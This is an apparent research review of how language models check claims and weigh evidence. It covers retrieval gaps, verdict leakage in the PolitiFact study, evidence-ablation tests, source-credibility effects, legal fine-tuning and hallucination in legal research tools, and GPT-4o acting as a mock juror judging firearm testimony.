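An accuracy score doesn't show whether a system failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore checked the same 293 claims twice, using a small open model. The first time, the system searched tiny collections built from the evidence that human annotators had relied on. A single hybrid search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

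The system still wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer. For 33 of them, the complete evidence was in the model's input. The model gave no definite verdict in 15 of those 33 cases. In the other 18, it gave one, but the checking program overrode it.

The second time, the system searched about twenty million Wikipedia passages or, for claims from the open web, all the archived pages collected for each claim. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model plan its questions or choose its own search tools did not make up the loss.

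Usmanova and colleagues measured the same gap by replacing the retrieved documents with the annotators' evidence, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. They also ran a small test of a recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 claims.

| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 81% |
| The claim and poorly retrieved documents | 38% |
| The claim and the annotators' evidence | 87% |

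Models judged claims slightly better with good evidence than with none, but much worse with bad evidence. Some of that drop may come from the scoring. When the documents don't settle a claim, a model that correctly answers "not enough information" is marked wrong if the claim has a definite answer. But a user who adds a weak search to a strong model could still get worse verdicts than without it.

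### The PolitiFact study

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates statements by politicians and social media users as True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire (both false and ridiculous). *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek would choose the same ratings as PolitiFact.

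The researchers collected PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024 and sampled 6,137 claims. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, then chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "Not enough information". Some models could also search the web. In another condition, every model received three, six or nine summaries of PolitiFact articles, which a search program chose from a database of 24,451. The table shows macro F1 for some of the models.

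| Model | From memory | With web search | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |

The standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32 from memory. Guessing randomly among the six ratings would score about 0.16, so the weakest model did no better than chance. Models that reason before answering scored 0.06 higher on average than comparable standard models. Web search greatly improved OpenAI's models but made Google's slightly worse, probably because Google's models rarely cited web pages.

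The summaries helped every model, raising macro F1 by an average of 233% across all models and settings. GPT-4o reached 0.90 with them, the best result for a standard model, and a version of GPT-4o with both web search and the summaries reached 0.92, the highest score in the study. DeVerna and colleagues concluded that the models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

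The scores for models answering from memory understate how well they judge truth. If PolitiFact rated a claim Pants on Fire and a model answered False, the answer counted as wrong, even though both ratings mean the claim is false. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the older GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when the only choices were true and false.

### What the summaries contained

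A more serious problem with the scores with summaries is that each summary ended with PolitiFact's own rating, in the form "(PolitiFact verdict: False)". For 98% of the claims, the search program's top six results included the summary of PolitiFact's article about that claim, so a model only had to find the matching summary and copy its rating.

This is verdict leakage, a test flaw in which the retrieved text already contains someone else's verdict. Removing the bracketed rating would not have fully fixed it, because GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries with instructions to focus on each article's main conclusion. DeVerna and colleagues report no test with the verdicts removed, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the evidence.

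The results with web search have the same weakness. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 46% of its answers, so it often had access to the published rating as well. Its score of 0.76 partly measures how often it found that article.

DeVerna and colleagues describe the format of the summaries openly. Because false claims often circulate for years, a program that recognises an old claim and passes on a professional's verdict could be very useful. But the 0.90 shows that models can find and repeat a human judgment, not that they can form one from evidence. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary for general readers from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, credits "high-quality, curated evidence" with the gain and never mentions the ratings, so its readers could easily miss this distinction.

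The study also tested what models did when the search missed the matching summary. The sensible answer was then usually "Not enough information", but the models often failed to recognise this and gave a rating anyway.

A court, like a model that hasn't been given the matching summary, nearly always has to judge a claim without an existing verdict. Before the trial about Cinnamon, nobody had investigated whether that car was dangerously hot and published a rating. The judge had to reach the first verdict, so a system that does well by finding existing verdicts would have found none.

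All 15 models are now out of date. The test of Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that newer models may do much better without documents, although that test used different claims and far fewer of them. Better models would not fix the leak, because even a model that could judge every claim by itself would get the same credit for copying the rating.

### Keeping the answer out of the documents

Verdict leakage was known before the PolitiFact study. In 2022, Max Glockner and others found that the evidence in some widely used tests often came from the same article that announced the verdict, as Lu and Setiawan (2026) describe in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*. Test designers now try to exclude such pages. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) removes results from more than 150 fact-checking websites, and Niwa and colleagues left two such sites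 off their approved list for the same reason.

Even with those sites blocked, a search may return a newspaper report of a fact-checker's conclusion. Designers therefore try to limit searches to pages published before the claim, as in *ClaimCheck* (2025). But search engines' date filters are unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers had since become known. For 41% of the questions, at least one page that passed the filter directly revealed the answer. Publishers update old pages without changing the date, and a page may display links to newer stories beside an old article.

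To measure the effect of later evidence, Lu and Setiawan dated the web pages in two existing tests and compared a model's verdicts with and without the later pages. In one test, the later pages raised accuracy from 78.2% to 84.4%. Only about half of that gain came from hindsight. The rest arose because excluding the later pages left many claims with little or no evidence. In the other test, later pages made almost no difference because the collection contained few of them.

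A model may also have learned the outcome in training, which no search filter can prevent. Lu and Setiawan replaced the names in claims with placeholders and gave the model no documents. The share of true claims that it labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. They interpret this as a sign that the model had been using the names to retrieve what happened from its training. That is plausible, but nobody can check a claim that an unnamed country has developed a vaccine against an unnamed disease, so a careful human might also hesitate to call it true.

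Hindsight can matter in court too. Whether somebody behaved reasonably may depend on what they could have known at the time, but a search today will mix early reports with later findings. Lu and Setiawan give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim in April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021.

### The same documents, different verdicts

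If documents settled a claim, every competent reader would reach the same verdict from them. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* They switched off search and gave four open models the same packet of passages for each of 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Each packet usually had eight short passages, which mixed the annotators' evidence on the claim with passages written for other claims. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

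| Reader | Correct out of 300 | Times it reached a verdict | Share of those that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, majority of five readings | 196 | 212 | 77% |

The third column leaves out answers of "not enough information". The smallest model was right most often, mainly because it gave a verdict more often. This does not show that small models read better in general, because the researchers developed their instructions using the 9B model and turned off written reasoning for all four. Even the best single model was wrong on 38% of the claims when given the annotators' evidence.

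According to one claim, two named men were jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage supplied as evidence described the attack, the court and the sentence, but called the men only "the pair". The 9B model accepted the claim, as the annotators had. The 27B model and Gemma labelled the evidence insufficient because nothing in it linked the two names to the attack. A newspaper's fact-checker can reasonably assume that the passage is about the same men, but a criminal trial might be entirely about whether the defendants were those men.

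For the majority vote in the last row, the 9B model read the passages in five different orders. On 8% of the claims, the vote was right and the model's single reading was wrong, or the reverse, although both used the same passages. The order of the documents in a case file should not affect what they prove.

The researchers also tried a more elaborate procedure, which they call a Tribunal. Two model roles select quotations for and against the claim, and an auditor interprets each quotation without being told which side it is meant to support. A program then works out the verdict from the quotations that remain. On its own, the Tribunal was right on only 153 to 164 claims, because it gave no verdict on almost half of them. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one and the 9B model's verdict otherwise raised the total to 195, almost the same as the majority vote.

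The outcome depended mostly on which model served as the auditor and hardly at all on which models argued the two sides. The process is only somewhat like a trial, because the two sides can't bring new evidence and the verdict depends on how one model interprets the evidence they select.

### Taking the evidence away

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested whether verdicts depend on documents by repeating part of their experiment with packets that contained only passages written for other claims. The 9B model still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims and the 27B model on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the fact-checkers' labels, so the models were probably answering from memory or using passages that happened to be relevant.

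Neither excuse applies to at least one verdict, on the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One passage in the packet, written about an unrelated news story, mentioned a prank website called React 365. The Tribunal with the 9B model in every role treated this as proof that the claim came from a prank website, and declared it refuted. A program had confirmed that the quotation appeared in the packet, but the quotation had nothing to do with vegans.

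Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed evidence more selectively in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. A model first labelled a claim and cited the sentences that supported its verdict. A program then deleted those sentences and ran the model again, repeating this for four rounds of deletions. A model that relied only on the document should switch to "not enough information" once the relevant sentences are gone.

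They measured the immediate effect with this formula:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ ÷ a₀

Here a₀ is the model's accuracy with the whole document, and a₁ is its accuracy after the first deletion, still measured against the original label. A score of 1 means that no verdict matched the original label after the deletion. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.44, so it kept 56% of its original accuracy. The table converts these scores and those for the last round into percentages, for claims based on Wikipedia.

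| Model | Whole document | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to abstain | 96% | 1% | 0% |

A high figure is good in only the first of the last three columns. GPT-4o mini still gave the original label for 39% of the claims after the sentences it had cited were deleted. Some of these verdicts may have been legitimate, because an article can support the same claim in several places. That explanation is less convincing after four deletions. Memory is the more likely cause, since models have usually seen Wikipedia in training. Research papers are less familiar to models, and on claims about them Llama 3.1 8B kept only 7% of its accuracy after the fourth deletion.

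The last two rows show why an accuracy score can't establish that a model used its documents. Both versions of Llama were right 96% of the time with the whole document. One version had ordinary fine-tuning on claims and evidence, and nearly all of its verdicts stayed the same when the evidence was removed. Deng and colleagues also trained the other version on examples with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the correct answer, and almost all of its verdicts changed after the first deletion.

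The models in this study were small or are now old, and stronger ones may follow their documents more closely. If they don't, the citations beneath an answer can mislead a lawyer, because a cited sentence may support the model's verdict even when the model based that verdict on something else.

### When sources disagree

A model that follows its documents faithfully can still get a claim wrong, because documents can be wrong or contradict each other. An early study of such conflicts, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024), considered the relevance and style of a text but not who had written it, according to *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026). Other early work cited in the 2026 paper found that models favour passages that agree with what they learned in training, information that appears often, and text written by language models.

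Schuster and colleagues tested how a claim's source influences 13 open models. They used invented people, buildings, companies and events so that the models could not rely on memory. Each model received two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. If a model gave one date a probability of 50% without sources and 60% when a government agency was named as its source, the preference would be 10 percentage points.

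The models preferred information with a named source to information without one. They generally ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Popularity is weak evidence of accuracy, though it is a reasonable rule of thumb if you know nothing else about the sources.

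The models preferred the government's table to a social media user's, but they shifted to the user's version when it appeared twice and the government's appeared once. Both copies came from the same user, so the second added no evidence. Yet the shift was almost as large as when two different users agreed. When the researchers named both users above a single copy of the table, the models mostly kept their preference for the government's. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of independent sources.

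Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training worked better, reducing the effect of repetition by up to 79%, but the researchers tried it on only one small model. Removing duplicates before the model reads the documents would also help, although this could miss differently worded articles that depend on the same original report.

Most of the models rarely answered that the question was impossible to settle when they had that option, even without any information about the sources. When the researchers asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer contradicted the model's earlier behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons, so the models' stated opinions about credibility did not reliably predict their choices.

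The experiment is deliberately artificial. The models could not write out their reasoning, and both versions of each fact were equally plausible. Real conflicts between documents offer more clues, and current commercial models may detect that two passages are copies. But repeated text is common in real document collections, where hundreds of websites may reprint the same press release.

A false detail in a single document can do even more harm. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) took fact-checkers' articles and used a model to remove the sentences that gave away the verdict. This made the test fairer than leaving the verdicts in, although the articles still contained the evidence the fact-checkers had selected. Shah then damaged the articles in various ways and gave them to two small models. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1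 8B on English claims.

| What the model read | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The article without its verdict | 80% |
| The same article with 40% of the most relevant sentences deleted | 56% |
| The same article with details changed in 40% of the most relevant sentences | 22% |
| The same article with details changed in 70% of the most relevant sentences | 17% |

Changing the evidence lowered scores much more than deleting it. A plausible false detail can lead the model to the wrong answer, whereas an article with missing sentences may still contain enough information to reach the right one. The scores counted only claims that fact-checkers had refuted, so a model that always answered "refuted" would have scored 100%. The absolute figures therefore mean little, but the fall from 80% to 17% is still large.

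The lower scores do not necessarily mean that the model misread anything. If somebody has altered the decisive figure in an article, a model that reads the article correctly and relies on it will give a wrong answer. Training models to rely more on their documents could make this worse, unless something else checks whether the documents are authentic.

### What a document can establish

Even if retrieval works perfectly and the model reports a passage accurately, this shows only that somebody wrote the passage. Whether to believe it depends on how the writer got the information, whether they had a reason to mislead, and whether anybody has changed the text since. The model usually has little information about any of this, and Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that it may rely on source type and repetition instead.

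A correct passage may also be about something else. The government page about shade in *Ross* had this problem, and so did the passages about "the pair" and React 365. A reader who quotes these texts correctly still has to decide whether they concern the people, place and time in dispute.

People rely on documents too. They give opinions on how long solar panels last without measuring it themselves, and judges accept official weather records as proof of the day's temperature. Good sources also make models more accurate. In Usmanova and colleagues' experiments, the annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, and passages chosen by annotators produced a similar improvement in the Japanese test. If a model with a good source is right more often than a person without one, it seems odd to object that the model is only repeating what it has read.

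For general facts, giving a model documents largely settles whether a claim is true. A current page from an electricity regulator is a better source for the price of a kilowatt-hour than most people's memories, and it makes little difference whether a person or a program finds it. A judge who wants to take judicial notice of the price can give the parties the page and ask whether they object.

The reply is weaker for disputed facts about a particular case, where people ask who made a record and why, compare it with other evidence, and question its author if they can. Unlike an official weather record, the witness statements and reports in a trial often come from people with an interest in the outcome, and a better search engine cannot settle which of them to believe.

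Unlike answering from memory, retrieval gives the parties a source to inspect and challenge. They can also use Deng and colleagues' method by deleting the cited passage and asking the same question again. If the model gives the same verdict, it did not depend on the passage.

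## Does training on law, or access to legal databases, help a model judge what happened?

Legal fine-tuning makes a model better at citing statutes, writing in the form of a judgment and predicting how a court will rule once the facts are settled. Access to legal databases reduces its errors about the law. The training texts and databases describe other cases, so they don't show whether a witness in a new case is mistaken.

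### What legal training changes

Legal fine-tuning makes a model more likely to use the wording of statutes, follow the usual order of a judgment, and cite the provisions that courts cite in each kind of dispute. Developers often add exercises in legal tasks. *LegalOne* (2026), a report on a family of Chinese legal models, describes exercises in recalling the exact text of statutes, listing every provision relevant to a case, and drafting indictments, defence pleadings and judgments "from given factual descriptions". In the drafting exercises, someone else has therefore already decided the facts.

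An early study, *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024), compared Mistral-7B, a small general model, with SaulLM, the same model after further training on legal documents. The 8,920 questions had short answers, such as which judge wrote the majority opinion in a case, and the models could reply "I don't know". Precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, was 63% for Mistral and 81% for SaulLM.

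| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59 | 35 | 6 |
| SaulLM | 49 | 11 | 40 |

When instructed to decline if unsure, SaulLM gave far fewer wrong answers than Mistral, but also fewer correct ones. Without that instruction, its precision was 63%, against 60% for Mistral. The legal training apparently added little knowledge of these facts, but made the model much better at declining questions it would have answered wrongly.

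More recent training has produced larger gains. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 2.73 million examples from Chinese law. Each example had a question and an answer from court documents, with a chain of reasoning between them that another model had generated. The reasoning is usually several times longer than the answer, so in ordinary training it accounts for most of the penalty that the model learns to reduce. The researchers therefore averaged the two parts separately:

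penalty = λ × (average penalty per token of reasoning) + (1 − λ) × (average penalty per token of the answer)

If the reasoning has 950 tokens and the answer has 50, the answer normally gets 5% of the weight. Setting λ to 0.5 raises that to 50%.

In a second stage, the model wrote its own answers and a program rewarded the better ones, mainly for matching the reference answers. Six temporary rewards covered layout, citation format, style, whether the cited statutes existed, and whether they fitted the conclusion. The table shows some of the scores before and after both stages, on a scale from 0 to 1.

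| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the right statutes | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Identifying the disputed issues | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Giving the court's reasons | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Naming the criminal charge | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Predicting whether a civil claim succeeds | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Predicting the sum owed in a civil case | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Overall average | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The trained model improved most at citing statutes, as one would expect from training on legal texts. Its average was also higher than that of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a general Google model, at 0.75. The trained model may have had an advantage, because its lead researcher also built the test, and both the training examples and the test cases came from Chinese court documents. But similar training on American-style case law also raised accuracy on a legal causation task, from 87% to 96%.

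These scores come from *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a test containing 3,462 Chinese judgments from 2019 to 2024. The model receives the procedural background and the court's findings of fact, then writes the legal reasoning and the ruling. A high score shows that the model can apply the law to facts a court has already found. The task is probably easier than it looks, because whoever wrote the findings knew the ruling and had reason to stress the facts that supported it.

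### Legal models and general models

Legal fine-tuning usually improves a model, but a stronger general model may still do better. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) reports that an open Chinese legal model outperformed the general model it was built on in every prediction task. In *ChJGBench*, the same legal model came last of nine, with an average of 0.37 on criminal cases, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.80. LegalOne, a newer legal model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.78 on criminal cases, level with much larger general models, but fell behind Gemini on civil cases (0.66 against 0.73) and administrative ones (0.57 against 0.68).

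*LexRubric* (2026) found a similar pattern on open-ended Chinese legal tasks, and suggests that most of the legal models did worse because they were older and smaller. That seems right, since a recent legal model can compete with general ones. The 30-billion-parameter model in *PoliLegalLM* (2026) scored 61.0 on LawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks, while a general model with 235 billion parameters scored 59.7.

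### Invented cases and legal research tools

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) measured how often general chatbots gave false answers about American case law. The researchers chose federal cases at random and asked four models direct questions, from whether a case existed to what the court had decided. ChatGPT 4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. The models did better on recent and prominent cases. They often accepted a false legal premise in the question. These rates describe models that are now obsolete.

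Legal publishers promised that retrieval would prevent hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting 202 questions to three commercial research tools. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not select only those the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

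People with legal training graded every answer. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

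All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. Many of the remaining errors involved real cases, which makes them harder to notice than errors involving invented ones. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had held in one case. In another, it described the defendant company's announced policy as the court's own conclusion. A similar mistake in fact-finding would present one side's allegation as an established fact.

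The tests ran between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, a January 2026 survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues, still lists legal hallucination among the problems that researchers have not systematically evaluated.

Newer work has tried to make models rely on the legal sources they receive. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for reasoning that agreed with the supplied text, then tested it on 173 bar exam questions. The text supported the reasoning behind 68% of its correct answers, up from 33% before the training. The published figures imply that overall accuracy rose less, from about 57% to 61%, so the training mainly changed how the model justified its answers. The "evidence" included passages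 of law, and the exam questions supplied the facts.

### The Polish appeal-board exam

An exam for would-be adjudicators shows that a model can know the law much better than it can apply it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. The exam had 50 multiple-choice questions about law, followed by a written judgment on a set of facts. The models had the same time limits as human candidates but could search statutes, commentary and past rulings, while the humans had to rely on memory.

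The Chamber's examiners marked the judgments, and the researchers also had another model, GPT-4o, mark them using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis.

| Model | Multiple choice | Judgment, marked by examiners | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 out of 100 | 88 out of 100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 out of 100 | 90 out of 100 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70% | 8 out of 100 | 85 out of 100 |

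Claude's 40% is misleadingly low because it answered only 30 questions in time and got 20 right. Candidates needed 50 points to pass the written part, and all three models failed. Each scored 0 out of 30 for using legal provisions and between 4 and 8 out of 30 for analysing the facts. Claude cited articles that do not exist, and GPT-4.1 "invented a problem not present in the case". GPT-4.1's judgment still looked professional enough to impress the examiners at first glance.

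In a separate test on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 extracted dates, fees and similar details with about 98% accuracy. It had more difficulty deciding which facts mattered and connecting them to the right rule. That finding comes from a single written case tested on models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

The researchers also had to decide what their system should do when the case description didn't mention a relevant fact, such as whether the appellant had sent the other side a copy of the appeal. They had it assume that the requirement had been met. This makes sense in an exam, where examiners usually mention a defect if they want candidates to find it. In a real dispute, the omission might mean that nobody sent the copy, and someone would have to find out.

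### Judgments as records of findings

Law students often learn to analyse a case in four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion. Linna and Linna point out that this scheme has no step for the facts. Judgments present the facts as the court's conclusions, reached after the evidence and argument. A model trained on judgments can learn how courts word those conclusions and which outcomes are common.

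Suppose developers train a model on thousands of burglary judgments, then ask it whether the defendant in a new case was at the scene. According to the file, a neighbour recognised him under a street light at two in the morning, but he says he was at his sister's. The model has learned that courts discuss the distance, the light and whether the witness knew the defendant. It can write equally convincing paragraphs accepting or rejecting the neighbour's evidence.

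The neighbour may have seen the defendant that night, or she may have seen his cousin and made an honest mistake. Her statement has the same words in either case, so the model receives the same text and computes the same probabilities. Training the model on another million burglary judgments would not help it tell which of the two happened.

A human judge who had only the file would face the same limit. But at a trial, a lawyer can ask the neighbour about the cousin, and either side can produce phone records or call the sister as a witness. Adding the phone records to the model's input may well improve its answer, but that would be due to the new evidence, and a general model could benefit from it too.

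A legal database doesn't supply the missing facts either. Even if it contained the defendant's earlier conviction, the conviction would show only what a court decided about a different night, and Rule 404 would generally stop the prosecution from using it to argue that he had done the same thing again.

Judgments are also an unrepresentative sample of disputes. Suppose the police investigate 1,000 burglary suspects and drop 600 of them for lack of evidence. Of the 400 who remain, 300 plead guilty and 100 go to trial, where the court finds that 85 were at the scene. A model trained on the trial judgments would learn that courts find the defendant present 85% of the time. But only 385 of the 1,000 suspects, or 38.5%, pleaded guilty or were found by a court to have been at the scene.

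Published collections narrow the sample further. Hu, Kong and colleagues acknowledge that *ChJGBench* may not represent unpublished cases. They also left out judgments with very short findings or reasoning, and deliberately included more of the rarer kinds of case, so its mix of cases differs from that in the courts.

### What past findings can still teach

Past judgments can contain some information about new cases. Judges learn from experience which explanations tend to fail under questioning, and a model could learn some of the same patterns from their judgments. Training on law also teaches a model which facts matter. If the law requires proof that a burglar entered the building, a trained model may notice that no witness described anyone going inside.

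The patterns can be expressed in numbers. Suppose a witness confidently identified the defendant in 80% of past cases where the court found the defendant present, and in 20% of cases where it did not. A confident identification would then be four times as common in the first group. If the chance that the defendant was there was 50% based on the other evidence, the identification would raise it to 80%.

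But the courts used those identifications to reach their findings, so the ratio of four to one partly measures how much courts trust confident witnesses. If judges believed every confident witness, the records would show that these witnesses were always right, no matter how often they were mistaken. To learn how often confident witnesses are right, researchers need cases where independent evidence, such as a DNA test, later established who was there.

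A model that predicts findings accurately may therefore repeat the courts' mistakes as well as their correct findings, and its score would not show which were which. Some judgments correct earlier errors, for example when an appeal court considers new evidence, but those cases are unlikely to be typical either. Past findings can suggest what to ask the neighbour and how cautious to be about her answer, but they cannot supply that answer.

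### Legal warrant and its limits

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers submitted cases and quotations that ChatGPT had invented, and the court sanctioned the lawyers. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that such inventions are only the simplest form of legal hallucination. They propose treating legal hallucination as a failure of warrant, meaning that the model makes a legal claim without authority that justifies it. The authority must exist, support the claim, apply to the situation, be current, and have the status the model gives it. A dissenting opinion, for instance, does not justify a claim about what the law requires.

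In one of their examples, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A model might say yes and cite the rule that sets a 30-day limit. The rule is real and concerns appeals, so someone checking the citation would find nothing wrong. But another part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

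Taranukhin and Shwartz also judge whether the model chose a suitable kind of response. If the deadline depends on a missing fact, the model should ask for it or limit its answer, while still explaining what it can. Refusing to answer would avoid false claims but withhold useful information.

They tested the method on six questions with three answers each, which contained 42 pairs of claims and authorities in total. They wrote the answers themselves and chose questions that would expose the problem, so the trial shows that people can apply the labels, but not how often real systems fail. They accept that the method costs more than checking answers against a key, and that experts will sometimes disagree because the law is unsettled.

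The proposal covers claims about law. The user's own facts are either given, or the model asks about them. But most of the proposal's conditions have counterparts for claims about facts.

| Authority for a claim about law | Evidence for a claim about facts |
|---|---|
| The statute or case exists | The testimony or document is in the trial record |
| It supports the claim | The witness said what the model reports |
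| It applies to this situation | It concerns this person, place and time |
| It is current | The witness has not withdrawn or corrected it |
| It has the status the model gives it | It is admitted evidence and not a lawyer's argument |

The first of these checks would have caught the invented police testimony in the New Mexico murder appeal, and the third would have caught the assumption that "the pair" in a news report were the two men named in a claim.

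A claim about facts can pass all five checks and still be false. A valid rule that gives someone 60 days to appeal makes the deadline 60 days, but the neighbour's testimony that she saw the defendant at the scene doesn't make it true that he was there. Even if the model reports her testimony accurately, and the testimony is admissible and concerns the right man and the right night, she may have mistaken his cousin for him.

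Conflicts between witnesses are also harder to resolve than conflicts between legal authorities. When two authorities disagree, their rank or date often determines which one prevails. No such rule decides between the neighbour and the sister, so the judge or jury must decide which of them to believe, if either.

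## How do models weigh testimony, expert evidence and whole case files?

A court rarely decides a case on a single claim. It has to decide how much weight to give an expert's conclusion after cross-examination, whether a witness is lying, and what the evidence as a whole shows. In experiments, criticism of an expert strongly affected a model's verdicts, but models given only a person's words detected lies barely better than chance, much as people do. Researchers who had models act as judges gave them the facts of the case, so those results show how models apply the law rather than how they establish facts.

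### One bullet and one expert

In *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment that Garrett, Scurich and Crozier ran with human mock jurors in 2020. In the invented case, a masked robber fires a shot into the floor of a convenience store. Two days later, police confiscate a 9 mm handgun from the defendant during a traffic stop. A firearms examiner compares the bullet from the store with test bullets fired from that gun, and there is almost no other evidence.

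The researchers told GPT-4o that it was a juror and gave it the case. It had to return a verdict under the usual instructions on reasonable doubt, estimate the probability that the defendant fired the shot, and rate the science behind the testimony. They varied three things:

- The expert stated his conclusion in one of seven ways, from "inconclusive" to a firm match.
- Half of the runs included a cross-examination. It brought out that the expert relied on personal judgement, had dismissed some differences between the bullets as "not meaningful", and claimed never to have made an error.
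- In half of the runs, the model also received parts of a 2016 report by the US president's scientific advisers. The report found that only one properly designed study had tested firearm examiners, and that they might wrongly declare a match as often as once in 46 cases.

Each combination was run 200 times, for a total of 5,600 verdicts. GPT-4o returned guilty verdicts in 9.4% of the runs, while 50.4% of the human jurors voted guilty. Of the model's 525 guilty verdicts, 521 came from runs without the cross-examination and 524 from runs without the report, so nearly all came from the quarter of runs that had neither. The last column of the table gives the model's conviction rate in those runs, calculated from the published counts.

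| Expert's conclusion | Human jurors | Model, all runs | Model with no cross-examination or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| The gun "cannot be excluded" | 39% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Markings in "complete agreement" | 55% | 6% | 24% |
| Match "more likely than not" | 60% | 10% | 38% |
| Plain statement of a match | 61% | 12% | 49% |
| Match to a "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | 55% | 19% | 73% |
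| Match in the US Justice Department's wording | 62% | 19% | 76% |

GPT-4o was therefore not always more cautious than people. When it had only the expert's own account, it convicted more often than the human jurors on the last two wordings. Its 38% conviction rate for "more likely than not" is hard to defend, because that phrase describes the civil standard of proof and the prosecution had little other evidence. The human jurors convicted even more often on that wording, and a fifth of them convicted when the expert had reached no conclusion.

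The model differed most from people in its response to the cross-examination, which had hardly affected the human jurors but almost eliminated the model's guilty verdicts. When the expert's finding was inconclusive, the cross-examination raised the model's estimate of how likely it was that the defendant had fired the gun. That makes sense, because the lawyer was then undermining a finding that had not helped the prosecution.

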